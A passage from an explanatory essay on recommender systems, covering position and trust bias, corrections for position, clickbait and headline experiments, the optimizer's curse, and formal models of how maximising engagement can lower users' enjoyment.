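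Google's first result is usually better than its second, so Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the two for some students to separate the effect of position from that of quality. On 36 of the swapped pages, independent judges rated the result now in second place as more relevant. Students clicked only the first result on ten of those pages and only the second on seven. When the first result was the better one, the split was 15 to 1. So students noticed quality, but being first partly made up for lower relevance, an effect the researchers call trust bias. A third group saw Google's results in reverse order, and the average position of a click moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, which again shows that students' trust in the ranking had limits.

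Only 16 people in the swapping experiment had usable eye-tracking data, five of them in the swapped group. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* is a later eye-tracking study whose title states its result. The hotel experiment found no sign that people trusted the ranking, perhaps because a hotel listing already gives the price, the stars and the review score. A web searcher has only a few lines of text to judge each result by, and so has more reason to rely on the ranking.

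Streaming services usually stack rows that the viewer can swipe sideways rather than show a single column, and the model fits this layout less well. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, used recordings of 87 people who each chose a film from 30 mock streaming screens, with ten rows of 15 films on each. By the time people clicked, they had looked at nearly all the films visible in the rows above their choice, and usually at the films to its right. They had often looked at rows further down too, which a strict satisficer would not have done. *Riding the Carousel* (2025), another eye-tracking analysis, found that people went back and forth between the first two rows.

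Position also mattered once people had looked at a film. The screens had their rows in random order, so films in the first row should have been no more attractive than those in the sixth. But people clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the second column of the first row, compared with 1.3% in the same column of the sixth. The gap was smaller in the third column and not significant in the other three visible columns. This evidence is weaker than it seems because everyone saw the same 30 screens, so each position held only 30 different films, and a few popular ones could have skewed the result. Participants also had to pick something from every screen, whereas people at home can stop without choosing anything.

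### When a ranking confirms itself

A recommender learns from the plays that its own rankings produce. Titles get more plays when they appear higher in a list, an effect called position bias. If the recommender treats plays per showing as a measure of merit, it will overrate titles that were shown in high positions.

In the three-title list with the clickbait first, the clickbait gets 0.60 plays per showing, the comedy 0.11 and the documentary 0.04. A system trained on those numbers would estimate that the clickbait is 17 times as attractive as the documentary, but the true ratio of acceptance probabilities is 2 to 1. If the documentary comes first, followed by the comedy and then the clickbait, the play rates are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12, and the same system would rank the documentary as the most attractive title. When γ is 0.7, each of the six possible orders produces play rates that fall from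 the first title to the last, so the data appear to support whichever order the service starts with.

Real rankings sometimes recover. In the video-on-demand experiment, a film that the company had moved up sold 15.9% less than a film that had earned the same place, and a film moved down sold 27.7% more. Likes followed the same pattern, so the misplaced films drifted back towards their true positions once the menu returned to ranking by likes. Swaps affected well-known films least, which Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest is because viewers already knew a lot about them from elsewhere. Viewers don't have that knowledge about an unknown creator's video, so it isn't protected in the same way. People could also like a film because they had enjoyed it, a check that a ranking based on plays doesn't have.

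Something outside the recommender can also start the loop. Zhang (2026) reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, intended to cut late-night use, raised it by 14.75% and raised total use by 2.18%. The effects persisted for weeks after the campaign ended. Zhang's explanation is that the campaign showed people content the recommender would not otherwise have tried on them, and when they responded to it, the recommender learned to show them more of it.

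### Correcting for position

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity, e, is the probability that the viewer looked at the title, and each play counts as 1/e plays. Over n visits, the estimated acceptance probability is

â = (1/n) × (y₁/e₁ + y₂/e₂ + … + yₙ/eₙ)

where y is 1 for a visit on which the viewer played the title and 0 otherwise. With the clickbait first, viewers reach the documentary on 11.8% of visits. In 1,000 visits it gets about 35 plays, each of which counts as 8.5. That makes 300, and the estimate is 0.30, which is right.

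The method needs the correct propensities, and a service doesn't see where its viewers look. If it assumes that γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, it will estimate the documentary's acceptance probability at 0.18. Randomising positions is the most reliable way to measure the propensities. Wu and colleagues describe YouTube occasionally promoting a random candidate to the top of the list, where nearly everyone will look at it, and using those cases to check the system's predictions. The drawback is that some users get a poor first suggestion.

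Large weights also make estimates noisy. Measuring the documentary at the bottom of this short list as precisely as the clickbait at the top takes about ten times as many visits. At position 50 the weights would be enormous, and a title that nobody sees has no plays to weight. Trust bias adds a different kind of error. If people are more willing to accept whatever is first, knowing who looked is not enough, because the chance that they accept a title they've seen also depends on its position.

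Joachims and colleagues tried a method that needs no propensities. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. In the unmanipulated searches, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. The method can only compare a clicked item with skipped items higher in the list.

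Neither correction addresses clickbait. Even perfect weights recover only each title's acceptance probability, so a system that ranks by the corrected numbers will put clickbait first more reliably than before. Joachims and colleagues' data contain a hint of the same problem. In the second round of their study, preferences inferred from clicks matched the judges' opinions of the search snippets 83% of the time, but their opinions of the actual pages only 78% of the time.

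### Recommendation and taste at Netflix

Personalisation makes it even harder to measure how much a show's position affects whether people play it. Netflix shows a crime series to people who like crime series, and many of them would have found it without help. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from viewers' existing tastes in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*.

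The data cover 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US Netflix members, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In the logit model fitted to these data, each member watches either one title or nothing each day. A title's utility is its match with the member's viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears in the large slot at the top of the page, among the top 25 recommendations or among the top 100. The estimate of the bonus comes from comparing members with similar histories, only some of whom saw the title recommended. Their recommendations differ partly because Netflix adds random variation.

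Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix gave some categories of title more prominence and others less, in eight groups of about a million members each. The shifts in viewing that the model predicted had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

They then used the model to simulate what members would watch if Netflix ranked titles in simpler ways.

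| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method standard around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

The concentration column uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared viewing shares, which is higher when a few titles account for most of the viewing. Even with random recommendations, Netflix would keep 84% of its engagement, in part because members would still have their own tastes and could search for what they want. The true losses might be larger, because the model doesn't account for members trusting a worse recommender less. But the comparison used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the loss from switching to that method might be smaller.

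These changes are simulated, unlike the results of Netflix's 2026 experiment on recommendation quality. Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day, which is not a direct measure of enjoyment. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, decline to make precise claims about what members gain.

Members are more likely to watch a title Netflix has recommended to them than an average member is to watch it unprompted, and the model also divides this gap into three parts. Taste accounts for 51.3%, because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 6.8% is the effect that recommending it would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9% arises because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would.

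The 6.8% is larger than it sounds, since recommending a typical title to an average member roughly triples the chance that they watch it. But that chance starts out tiny, and a recommendation has a much larger effect on someone who was already close to watching. Targeting such members helps titles of middling popularity the most, because the biggest hits already appeal to nearly everyone and the most obscure titles may have too few potential fans for Netflix to find.

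## Clickbait, expectations and disappointment

The ordering rules so far treat each title's appeal as fixed, but a new name or picture can change it quickly. Clickbait is a title whose name or picture makes its appeal much higher than the enjoyment it gives. In the three-title list, the enjoyment of clickbait B is 3.25 below its appeal. The enjoyment of documentary A is 2.52 above its appeal, but most viewers who consider it don't watch it.

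Researchers who study news often define clickbait more narrowly. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish headlines, uses the word only for headlines that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious. That definition would include a teasing headline on an excellent article but exclude a wildly exaggerated one that leaves nothing out. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait as a style of writing from clickbait as any text optimised for clicks. Defining clickbait as a gap between appeal and enjoyment also has a drawback, because the same title can be clickbait for one viewer and a fair description for another.

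### How headlines and pictures raise appeal

Leaving something out of a headline works because people dislike knowing half a story. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reviews laboratory studies in which people were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they were about 50% confident that they knew it. Upworthy, a website that shared videos and stories about social issues, built its headlines on this idea. One of its first successes was a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views after Upworthy gave it a new title, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

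A headline can withhold information with a single word. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media?* (2017) gives the example "This Twitter User Says She Was Suspended After Criticising Taylor Swift", where "This" refers to someone named only in the article. Other headlines exaggerate by overstating an article's main points, playing up conflict or sounding more negative than the article, according to *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*.

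Pictures can mislead without being false. A thumbnail showing the only explosion in a slow drama is a real frame from the film, but it doesn't represent the other ninety minutes. We can learn little about pictures from the large headline experiments described below, because Upworthy's public records identify each image only by a code.

Some ways of making articles more appealing are harmless. In an experiment with 524 people, *Reading dies in complexity* found that readers preferred simply worded headlines to complex ones (odds ratio 2.83). Writers can also spark curiosity without tricking readers. In two experiments described in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people took a short test before deciding whether to read each chapter of an article. Those who learned that they had got only a third of the answers right were more likely to read the chapter than those who got no feedback.

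### What headline experiments found

Upworthy tested its headlines by showing visitors different versions at random and counting clicks. It later released the results of about 32,000 such tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. These results are unusually useful here because every version of a headline led to the same article, so any difference in clicks came from the headline's appeal rather than the article's quality.

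In one test, 1.10% of viewers clicked on a headline that said only that the writer had known which one a girl would pick, "But It Still Crushed Me". A version that mentioned cartoons and "something incredibly troubling" about the world had a click rate of 0.66%. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

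Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive, with the same image in each pair. Negative words again helped a headline win, as did greater length, "a" or "an", and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", while "we" made it less likely to win. They estimated that a headline containing "I" would beat an otherwise similar one without it about 56% of the time. They found no clear effect of positive words, readability, "the" or "you". The result for positive words differs from Robertson and colleagues', although the estimate pointed in the same direction. The methods also differed, as Gligorić and colleagues recorded only whether such words were present and which headline won.

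Together, these features predicted the winning headline 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among pairs with large differences in clicks, accuracy peaked at 58.3%. Word counts therefore capture only a small part of what makes a headline appealing, and adding a negative word and a pronoun does not guarantee that a headline will win.

Studies of headlines that withhold information have had mixed results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier comparisons between curiosity headlines and plain summaries, of which three favoured the summaries, two favoured the curiosity headlines and four found no clear difference. They suspected that the outcome depended on how vague the headlines were to begin with. To check, they scored Upworthy's headlines for concreteness using ratings of individual words, in which "tomato" scores 5 out of 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

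Across 8,977 tests, the effect of concreteness did change direction. Where all the headlines in a test were very vague, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. Where all were very concrete, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. Upworthy's headlines were more often too concrete than too vague, since being more concrete significantly reduced clicks in a range covering 50.9% of tests and increased them in a range covering only 8.7%. But Upworthy's visitors may have had an unusual taste for teasing headlines.

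Clickbait does not always attract more readers. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) found in two studies that clickbait headlines made people no more curious than other headlines did. Their third study compared four automatic clickbait detectors, which agreed on only 47% of cases, so researchers who use different detectors may not be studying the same thing. In Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*, the team suggests that clickbait may have become too common to stand out, or that media criticism may have made people wary of it.

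Upworthy's history is consistent with readers tiring of the style. In Robertson and colleagues' model, the odds of a click were about 27% lower for a story published one standard deviation later in the site's life. Changes in the audience or in the stories could also explain this, because Upworthy didn't randomise publication dates.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have randomized visitors properly, probably because a web cache showed everyone the same headline until it refreshed. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

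A more serious limit is that Upworthy counted clicks but didn't ask readers whether they enjoyed the article. Its tests show which headlines attract more clicks, but not which ones promise more than the article delivers.

### Why the top recommendation disappoints without deception

Even if every creator is honest, the title at the top of a ranked list tends to be worse than it looks. A recommender can only estimate how much a viewer will enjoy each title, and the highest estimate is especially likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

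Suppose a service estimates the value of ten titles and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The titles' true values vary around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. Each estimate has a random error that also has a variance of 1 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the recommended title's true value averages only 1.09. This is because error and true value contribute equally to the variation in the estimates, so on average half of any high estimate is error.

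| Titles to choose from | Average estimate for the top title | Average true value | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

With a larger catalogue, the viewer gets a better title and is also more disappointed by it. The service can prevent this by shrinking each estimate towards the average before presenting it:

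shrunk estimate = estimate × V / (V + W)

Here V is the variance of the true values and W is the variance of the errors. In this example both are 1, so the service should halve every estimate. The top title out of ten then has an average estimate of 1.09, which matches its average true value. Some viewers will still be disappointed, but others will be pleasantly surprised to the same extent.

Halving every estimate leaves the order unchanged, so the service recommends the same title but promises less. If some estimates are less reliable than others, they shrink more, which can change the order. For example, an obscure film's estimate of 3, with an error variance of 3, shrinks to 0.75, while a well-known film's estimate of 2, with an error variance of 0.25, shrinks to 1.6. The well-known film should therefore go first.

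The same thing happens inside a viewer's head. The comedy's appeal of 1.75 is below the satisficing viewer's threshold of 2, so they play it only on evenings when they happen to overrate it. On those evenings they expect an enjoyment of 2.71 on average but get 2. This assumes that their estimates vary from evening to evening only through misjudgement. If people sometimes really are in the mood for a comedy, some of the extra enjoyment they expect will be real.

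Clickbait makes the curse worse because it adds errors that are all in the same direction. A system that ranks by appeal favors the items that promise the most, and creators who are paid per play have a reason to supply them.

### Recommendations change what people expect

An overestimate inside a ranking system will disappoint viewers only if it affects what they expect. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested whether it does on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would be most likely to recommend and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers also asked users how good they expected films in the first and second groups to be, which made users think about those films without telling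 them anything new. They did neither with the third group.

Over six months, more than 1,000 users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those the researchers had only asked about, and 3.0% of those in the recommendation group. So reminding users that a film existed explained little of the effect. When users had been unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It also raised their chance of visiting the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points. The true effect on beliefs may be larger, because Aridor and colleagues could measure it only for films that users hadn't watched after the recommendation.

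MovieLens shows each user a predicted personal rating, like the match scores on some streaming services. The experiment suggests that people partly adopt this number as their own expectation. If so, an accurate score will reduce disappointment, while the raw estimate for a top-ranked film will increase it through the optimizer's curse.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) collected 28,457 expectations about films that users hadn't seen for *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. Users were more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it and felt sure about that. But they answered fewer than 1% of the requests for their expectations, and those who answered may not be typical.

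### Expectations and satisfaction

It seems obvious that a broken promise makes people less satisfied, but a promise can also make an experience seem better. Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory, published in 1980, allows for both effects. It holds that satisfaction depends on what someone expected and on how far the experience exceeded or fell short of it. A simple version is

S = gE + h(v − E)

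where S is satisfaction, E is expected enjoyment, v is actual enjoyment, and g and h are positive weights. If a more flattering description raises E by one unit without changing v, satisfaction changes by g − h. Hype therefore lowers satisfaction only when h is larger than g. Take a comedy with an enjoyment of 2. If g is 0.5 and h is 1, satisfaction is 1 for someone who expected 2 and 0.5 for someone who expected 3. With the weights swapped, overselling raises it from 2 to 2.5.

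Experiments on displayed scores give some support to the second case. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a predicted rating before they watched a television programme and asked for their own rating afterwards. People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen. Viewers may accept a small exaggeration but react against a large one, so this result doesn't show that they forgive clickbait. But ratings given after watching aren't independent of the score shown before, so if a service displays inflated scores, the ratings it gets back will partly confirm them. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022) describes how this can pollute the data that later recommendations rely on.

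Ghanem and colleagues also built a version of Oliver's idea into a simulation of 610 film-watchers. Each simulated viewer expects a recommended film to be among the best available to them. Their trust in the service is the share of their past experiences that were good, with each experience weighted by the square of its distance from what they expected, so one film that falls short by two points offsets four that each exceed expectations by one point. Over the long run, the most profitable recommender gave 90% of the weight to viewers' predicted enjoyment and 10% to the service's profit margin. It earned about 20% more total profit than a recommender that considered only one of the two. These results depend on the assumption that trust works this way, which the simulation can't test.

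A direct test would randomise how a film or article is described and then ask people how much they enjoyed it. Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023) did part of this in *Concentrating on the Impact*, a study of explanations. They gave 114 people a short explanation of why a recipe or flat suited them, and asked how likely they were to choose it. Later they showed the same item with its full description and asked again, without saying it was the same one.

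On a five-point scale, participants gave ratings 0.2 points higher when an explanation stressed benefits, such as support for losing weight, than when they saw the full description. Their ratings were 0.3 points lower when the explanation only listed features. These differences were small, and participants gave their ratings without cooking the recipe or moving into the flat. At most, the study suggests that explanations stressing benefits oversell an item slightly and that lists of features undersell it.

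Previews could help in a different way, by reducing the error in people's guesses. In the ten-title example, if a preview cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the average disappointment with the top choice would fall from 1.09 to 0.34, and the choice would be better. This assumes that the preview is a fair sample of the title, unlike a trailer made of the best jokes.

### Plays that people regret

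Platforms often record a disappointing item as a success because the user clicked on it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, using surveys, usage records and an experiment. They use "hesitation" to mean being unsure whether an item is interesting and needing more time or information to decide. They use "tolerance" to mean starting on an item out of curiosity and continuing after realising that it isn't what one wanted.

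Their two surveys received 6,644 and 3,864 responses, of which 5,556 and 2,879 were usable. In the first, 94% of people said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt their time had been wasted, after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. The respondents came from a Chinese website for software developers, and several questions were worded in a way that encouraged people to say yes. People also often stay with services they say they would leave.

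Zou and colleagues then studied behaviour on Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. On Taobao they counted an item as tolerated if the user clicked on it but didn't buy it, save it or add it to their basket. On Kuaishou they counted a video as tolerated if the user watched less of it than their own average. On both platforms, users who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

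The Taobao result could instead reflect unusually busy weeks. Someone who had one would have made more clicks of every kind, including wasted ones, and would probably click less the following week anyway. The definition is also very broad. Most people look at many things they don't buy, often happily, and every viewer watches some videos for less than their own average.

The experiment, run on the home page of a Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users, is stronger evidence. The service had trained its ranking model to treat every click as a success. Zou and colleagues changed this so that a play counted as a full success only if the user watched more of the video than they usually did. Shorter plays counted as failures for two groups of users and as weak successes for two others, with less weight the shorter the play. The experiment lasted seven days, with 80,000 users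 in each group and a control group of similar size.

| Group | How the model treated short plays | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failures | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Failures | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak successes | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak successes | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four groups, people spent less time on the platform but were more likely to return the next day. This would be expected if some of the lost time was time they would have regretted. No single group's result is convincing, because the daily change in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. But retention was higher in 21 of the 28 daily readings, which would be unlikely if the intervention had no effect.

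A week is too short to show whether the gain lasts, and people may return the next day without being satisfied. The result also doesn't prove that disappointment was the cause. How much of a video someone watches may be a better guide to their interests than whether they clicked, even if the shorter plays never disappointed them.

### Honest descriptions and their cost

Relabelling plays helps a recommender learn from disappointment after it happens, but a more accurate description can prevent the disappointment. *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022) proposes an automatic way to do this for news and social media, by finding the fact that a headline withholds and showing it to readers before they click. If the article offers nothing else, they can skip it without missing anything.

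Suppose the service rewrites the descriptions in the three-title list. The clickbait's acceptance probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the documentary's rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the comedy's stays at 0.4. In the satisficing model, the documentary's appeal has then risen to 2 and the clickbait's has fallen to 0.72. The descriptions still aren't perfectly accurate, because if appeal matched enjoyment exactly, about 98% of viewers who looked at the documentary would play it, and almost nobody would play the clickbait.

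The table shows what happens if the service goes on sorting by appeal and the continuation probability is still 0.7.

| Descriptions corrected | Order by appeal | Plays per visit | Enjoyment per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, C, A | 0.747 | −0.23 |
| Documentary only | B, A, C | 0.779 | +0.04 |
| Clickbait only | C, A, B | 0.547 | +1.28 |
| Both | A, C, B | 0.655 | +2.27 |

With both descriptions corrected, sorting by appeal produces the order A, C, B. Previously, the service needed to know how much viewers would enjoy each title to produce this order. Even if the service kept the old order of B, C, A, enjoyment would rise from −0.23 to +0.93, because most viewers would now skip the clickbait.

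Correcting the clickbait produces most of the benefit, but on its own it reduces the service's plays by 27%. If the service also describes the undersold documentary accurately, plays fall by only 12%. A platform worried about engagement therefore has a reason to promote its undersold titles better while toning down the oversold ones.

Toning down every description would be a mistake. Suppose that, to avoid disappointing viewers, the service changes the corrected descriptions so that every title sounds one unit less enjoyable. Viewers then play something on only 22% of visits, and average enjoyment falls from 2.27 to 0.75. Hardly anyone feels let down, but most people leave without watching a documentary that they would have loved.

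The loss from underselling a film is hard to see. Someone who skips the film never learns what they missed, so they have nothing to complain about, and the service records only that the film didn't appeal to them. An oversold film, by contrast, leaves evidence such as short plays, poor ratings and complaints.

Modesty is also riskier where exaggeration is common. In the ten-title example, a viewer who has learned to halve every score will have accurate expectations of a service that displays raw estimates. If the service starts halving the scores itself and the viewer doesn't notice, they will expect only 0.54 from a title worth 1.09. An honest creator on a platform full of clickbait has the same problem, because viewers will discount an accurate description as heavily as an exaggerated one.

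## Why maximising engagement can lower enjoyment

Accurate descriptions help viewers who would otherwise misjudge a title, but they don't help someone who knows that another hour of short videos will waste the evening and watches anyway, or someone who would love opera but has never seen any on the home page. Several formal models show how a system that maximises engagement can serve such people badly even though nobody has deceived them.

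### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. The paper opens with a party host who makes a similar mistake. The host sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips, takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl. The guest finishes those chips too and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer.

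Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the item the user has just watched was gripping, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account that the impulsive self may take over again. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. In the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones.

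Two probabilities determine how long a visit lasts. The span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The moreishness, p, is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still watches p/(1 − p) further items on average before one fails to grip them. While the reflective self is interested, each item gives enjoyment v. After that, items give it nothing, and each one costs W, the value of the time it takes. The averages are therefore

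items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

enjoyment per visit = v/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the second figure is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose every item has an enjoyment of 2, like the comedy in the three-title example. The user wants five items per visit (q = 0.8), and W is 1. The platform then makes its feed increasingly moreish and changes nothing else.

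| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Unwanted items | Enjoyment per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Sessions get longer as p rises to about 0.91, where the user watches 15 items and gets no net enjoyment from them. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero net enjoyment. Measuring retention would not reveal the loss of enjoyment either, because this user keeps coming back as long as a visit gives any net enjoyment. In a real population, people with better things to do would leave first, so long sessions combined with a shrinking number of users are a warning sign for a platform.

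Moreishness can increase enjoyment if gripping items are also more enjoyable. If v is 2 + p, enjoyment rises with p until it peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55. A platform that maximises engagement raises p further, to about 0.94, where the user watches nearly 20 items and again gains nothing.

Maximising engagement can also lower enjoyment when no user lacks self-control. Someone who wants to pair their headphones with their phone would like one short video that explains how. If the platform offers a series of poor videos instead, they may watch five. If the good video gives an enjoyment of 10 and each poor one gives 1, engagement rises from one video to five while enjoyment falls from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

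Engagement is therefore a safe target if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally enjoyable, because longer sessions can then only mean that people want more. The theorem also limits the possible loss. If p never exceeds 0.05, every item's enjoyment is within 0.1 of 2, and W is 1, maximising engagement lowers the user's enjoyment by at most 1.16 units, out of the roughly 10 that a five-item session can give.

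### Finding out which self is watching

A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell whether a longer session came from a longer span or from greater moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. The platform can survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably good but also very moreish. The platform can also insert a suggested break into the feed. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on, while someone staying only on impulse will probably leave. Autoplay removes a break, so a type of video that gains unusually many plays from it is probably moreish.

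The number of options on the screen also affects enjoyment. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one will is 36% with two thumbnails and 89% with ten. More options give the reflective self a better choice but leave it in charge less often. In most of the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues examined, maximising engagement led to more options than were best for the user. The exceptions arise because a reflective self that fears getting stuck may become less willing to stay.

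The model assumes that the reflective self knows how moreish the feed is, so enjoyment never falls below zero. A user who always overestimates their self-control would keep returning to a feed that made them worse off, so the model may understate the harm to such people.

Some evidence suggests that people want different things on reflection than they do in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on DVD rentals in which people felt they should watch documentaries but wanted to watch action films at the time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who use social media divided coins among news sources to show what they wanted in their feeds. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources any more than with others. Feeds based on their stated preferences were less similar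 to the most engaging feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

People may also give coins to newspapers they think they ought to read, without wishing they had read them. Cunningham says that, in his experience, answers to survey questions like "was this worth your time?" usually correlate closely with engagement, and that people often rate misinformation as worth their time. If so, asking people for their considered view doesn't always give a very different answer from watching what they do.

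Self-control problems can also develop over time. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who choose partly by habit and partly by planning. When the recommender maximised engagement, most users who found nearly all content addictive ended up overusing the platform, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few in either group settled into moderate use.

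Livella and colleagues then added a second module, which was rewarded when users stayed away and penalised when they stayed too long. On its own, this module drove many users off the platform entirely. Moderate use became much more common once both modules learned from every interaction. The researchers had built the harmful after-effects of long sessions into the simulation, so it can't show how common overuse is among real people.

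### Temptation and the alternative

The chips model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask instead which item people choose. Each item has an enrichment, which is its lasting value to the user, and a temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choosing. Users pick the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

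The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. Someone with a low λ chooses mostly on impulse. Unlike the appeal of clickbait, temptation doesn't depend on the user being mistaken about the item, and they may know that it has little to offer.

The options always include something outside the platform. Suppose a user with a λ of 0.25 is considering some online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
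|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Gambling (outside the platform) | −2 | 7 | 4.75 |

A service that ranks by enrichment recommends the lecture, and the user leaves to gamble instead. One that ranks by clicks recommends the cat videos, which are better for the user than gambling. The best recommendation is the science show, because it is the most enriching item that the user will choose over gambling. But if the service adds cat videos to the same screen, the user picks those, and their enrichment falls from 6 to 1. In standard models, an extra option can't hurt a user who is free to ignore it, but in this model it can do unlimited harm.

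Now suppose the user is a student whose alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 0. Revision scores only 2.25, so the student would choose even the lecture over it. The service would do best to recommend nothing, or something that scores lower than revision.

One of the researchers learned about outside options from Netflix's DVD service. They ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

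Anwar and colleagues prove that a service with full information should recommend, in each round, the single item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user will get if they turn it down. If a is the chance that the user accepts the item, this is

a × enrichment of the item + (1 − a) × average enrichment of the alternative

The average for the alternative is the same whichever item the service shows. Subtracting it leaves *av*, where *v* is the item's advantage over the alternative. This is the same as the earlier rule for a screen with a single slot, although the account of human choice is different.

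In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this rule beat four simpler ones. How the simpler rules compared with each other depended on what users would otherwise be doing. When those alternatives were worse than the platform's items, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings or by enrichment because it kept users away from the alternatives. When the alternatives were better, ranking by clicks or ratings mostly lowered enrichment by drawing users away from them. A platform therefore can't tell whether its engagement is good for people without knowing their alternatives.

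The rule also did best in a test based on MovieLens film ratings, but this is weak evidence. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people turned down, so the researchers constructed that data, fitted their model to it, and treated the fitted model as the truth when comparing the rules. The approach also relies on people giving enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it, which is plausible but needs testing. It works better for services like Netflix, where people pick a title, than for feeds where seeing a post is much the same as consuming it.

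### Can users retrain the system?

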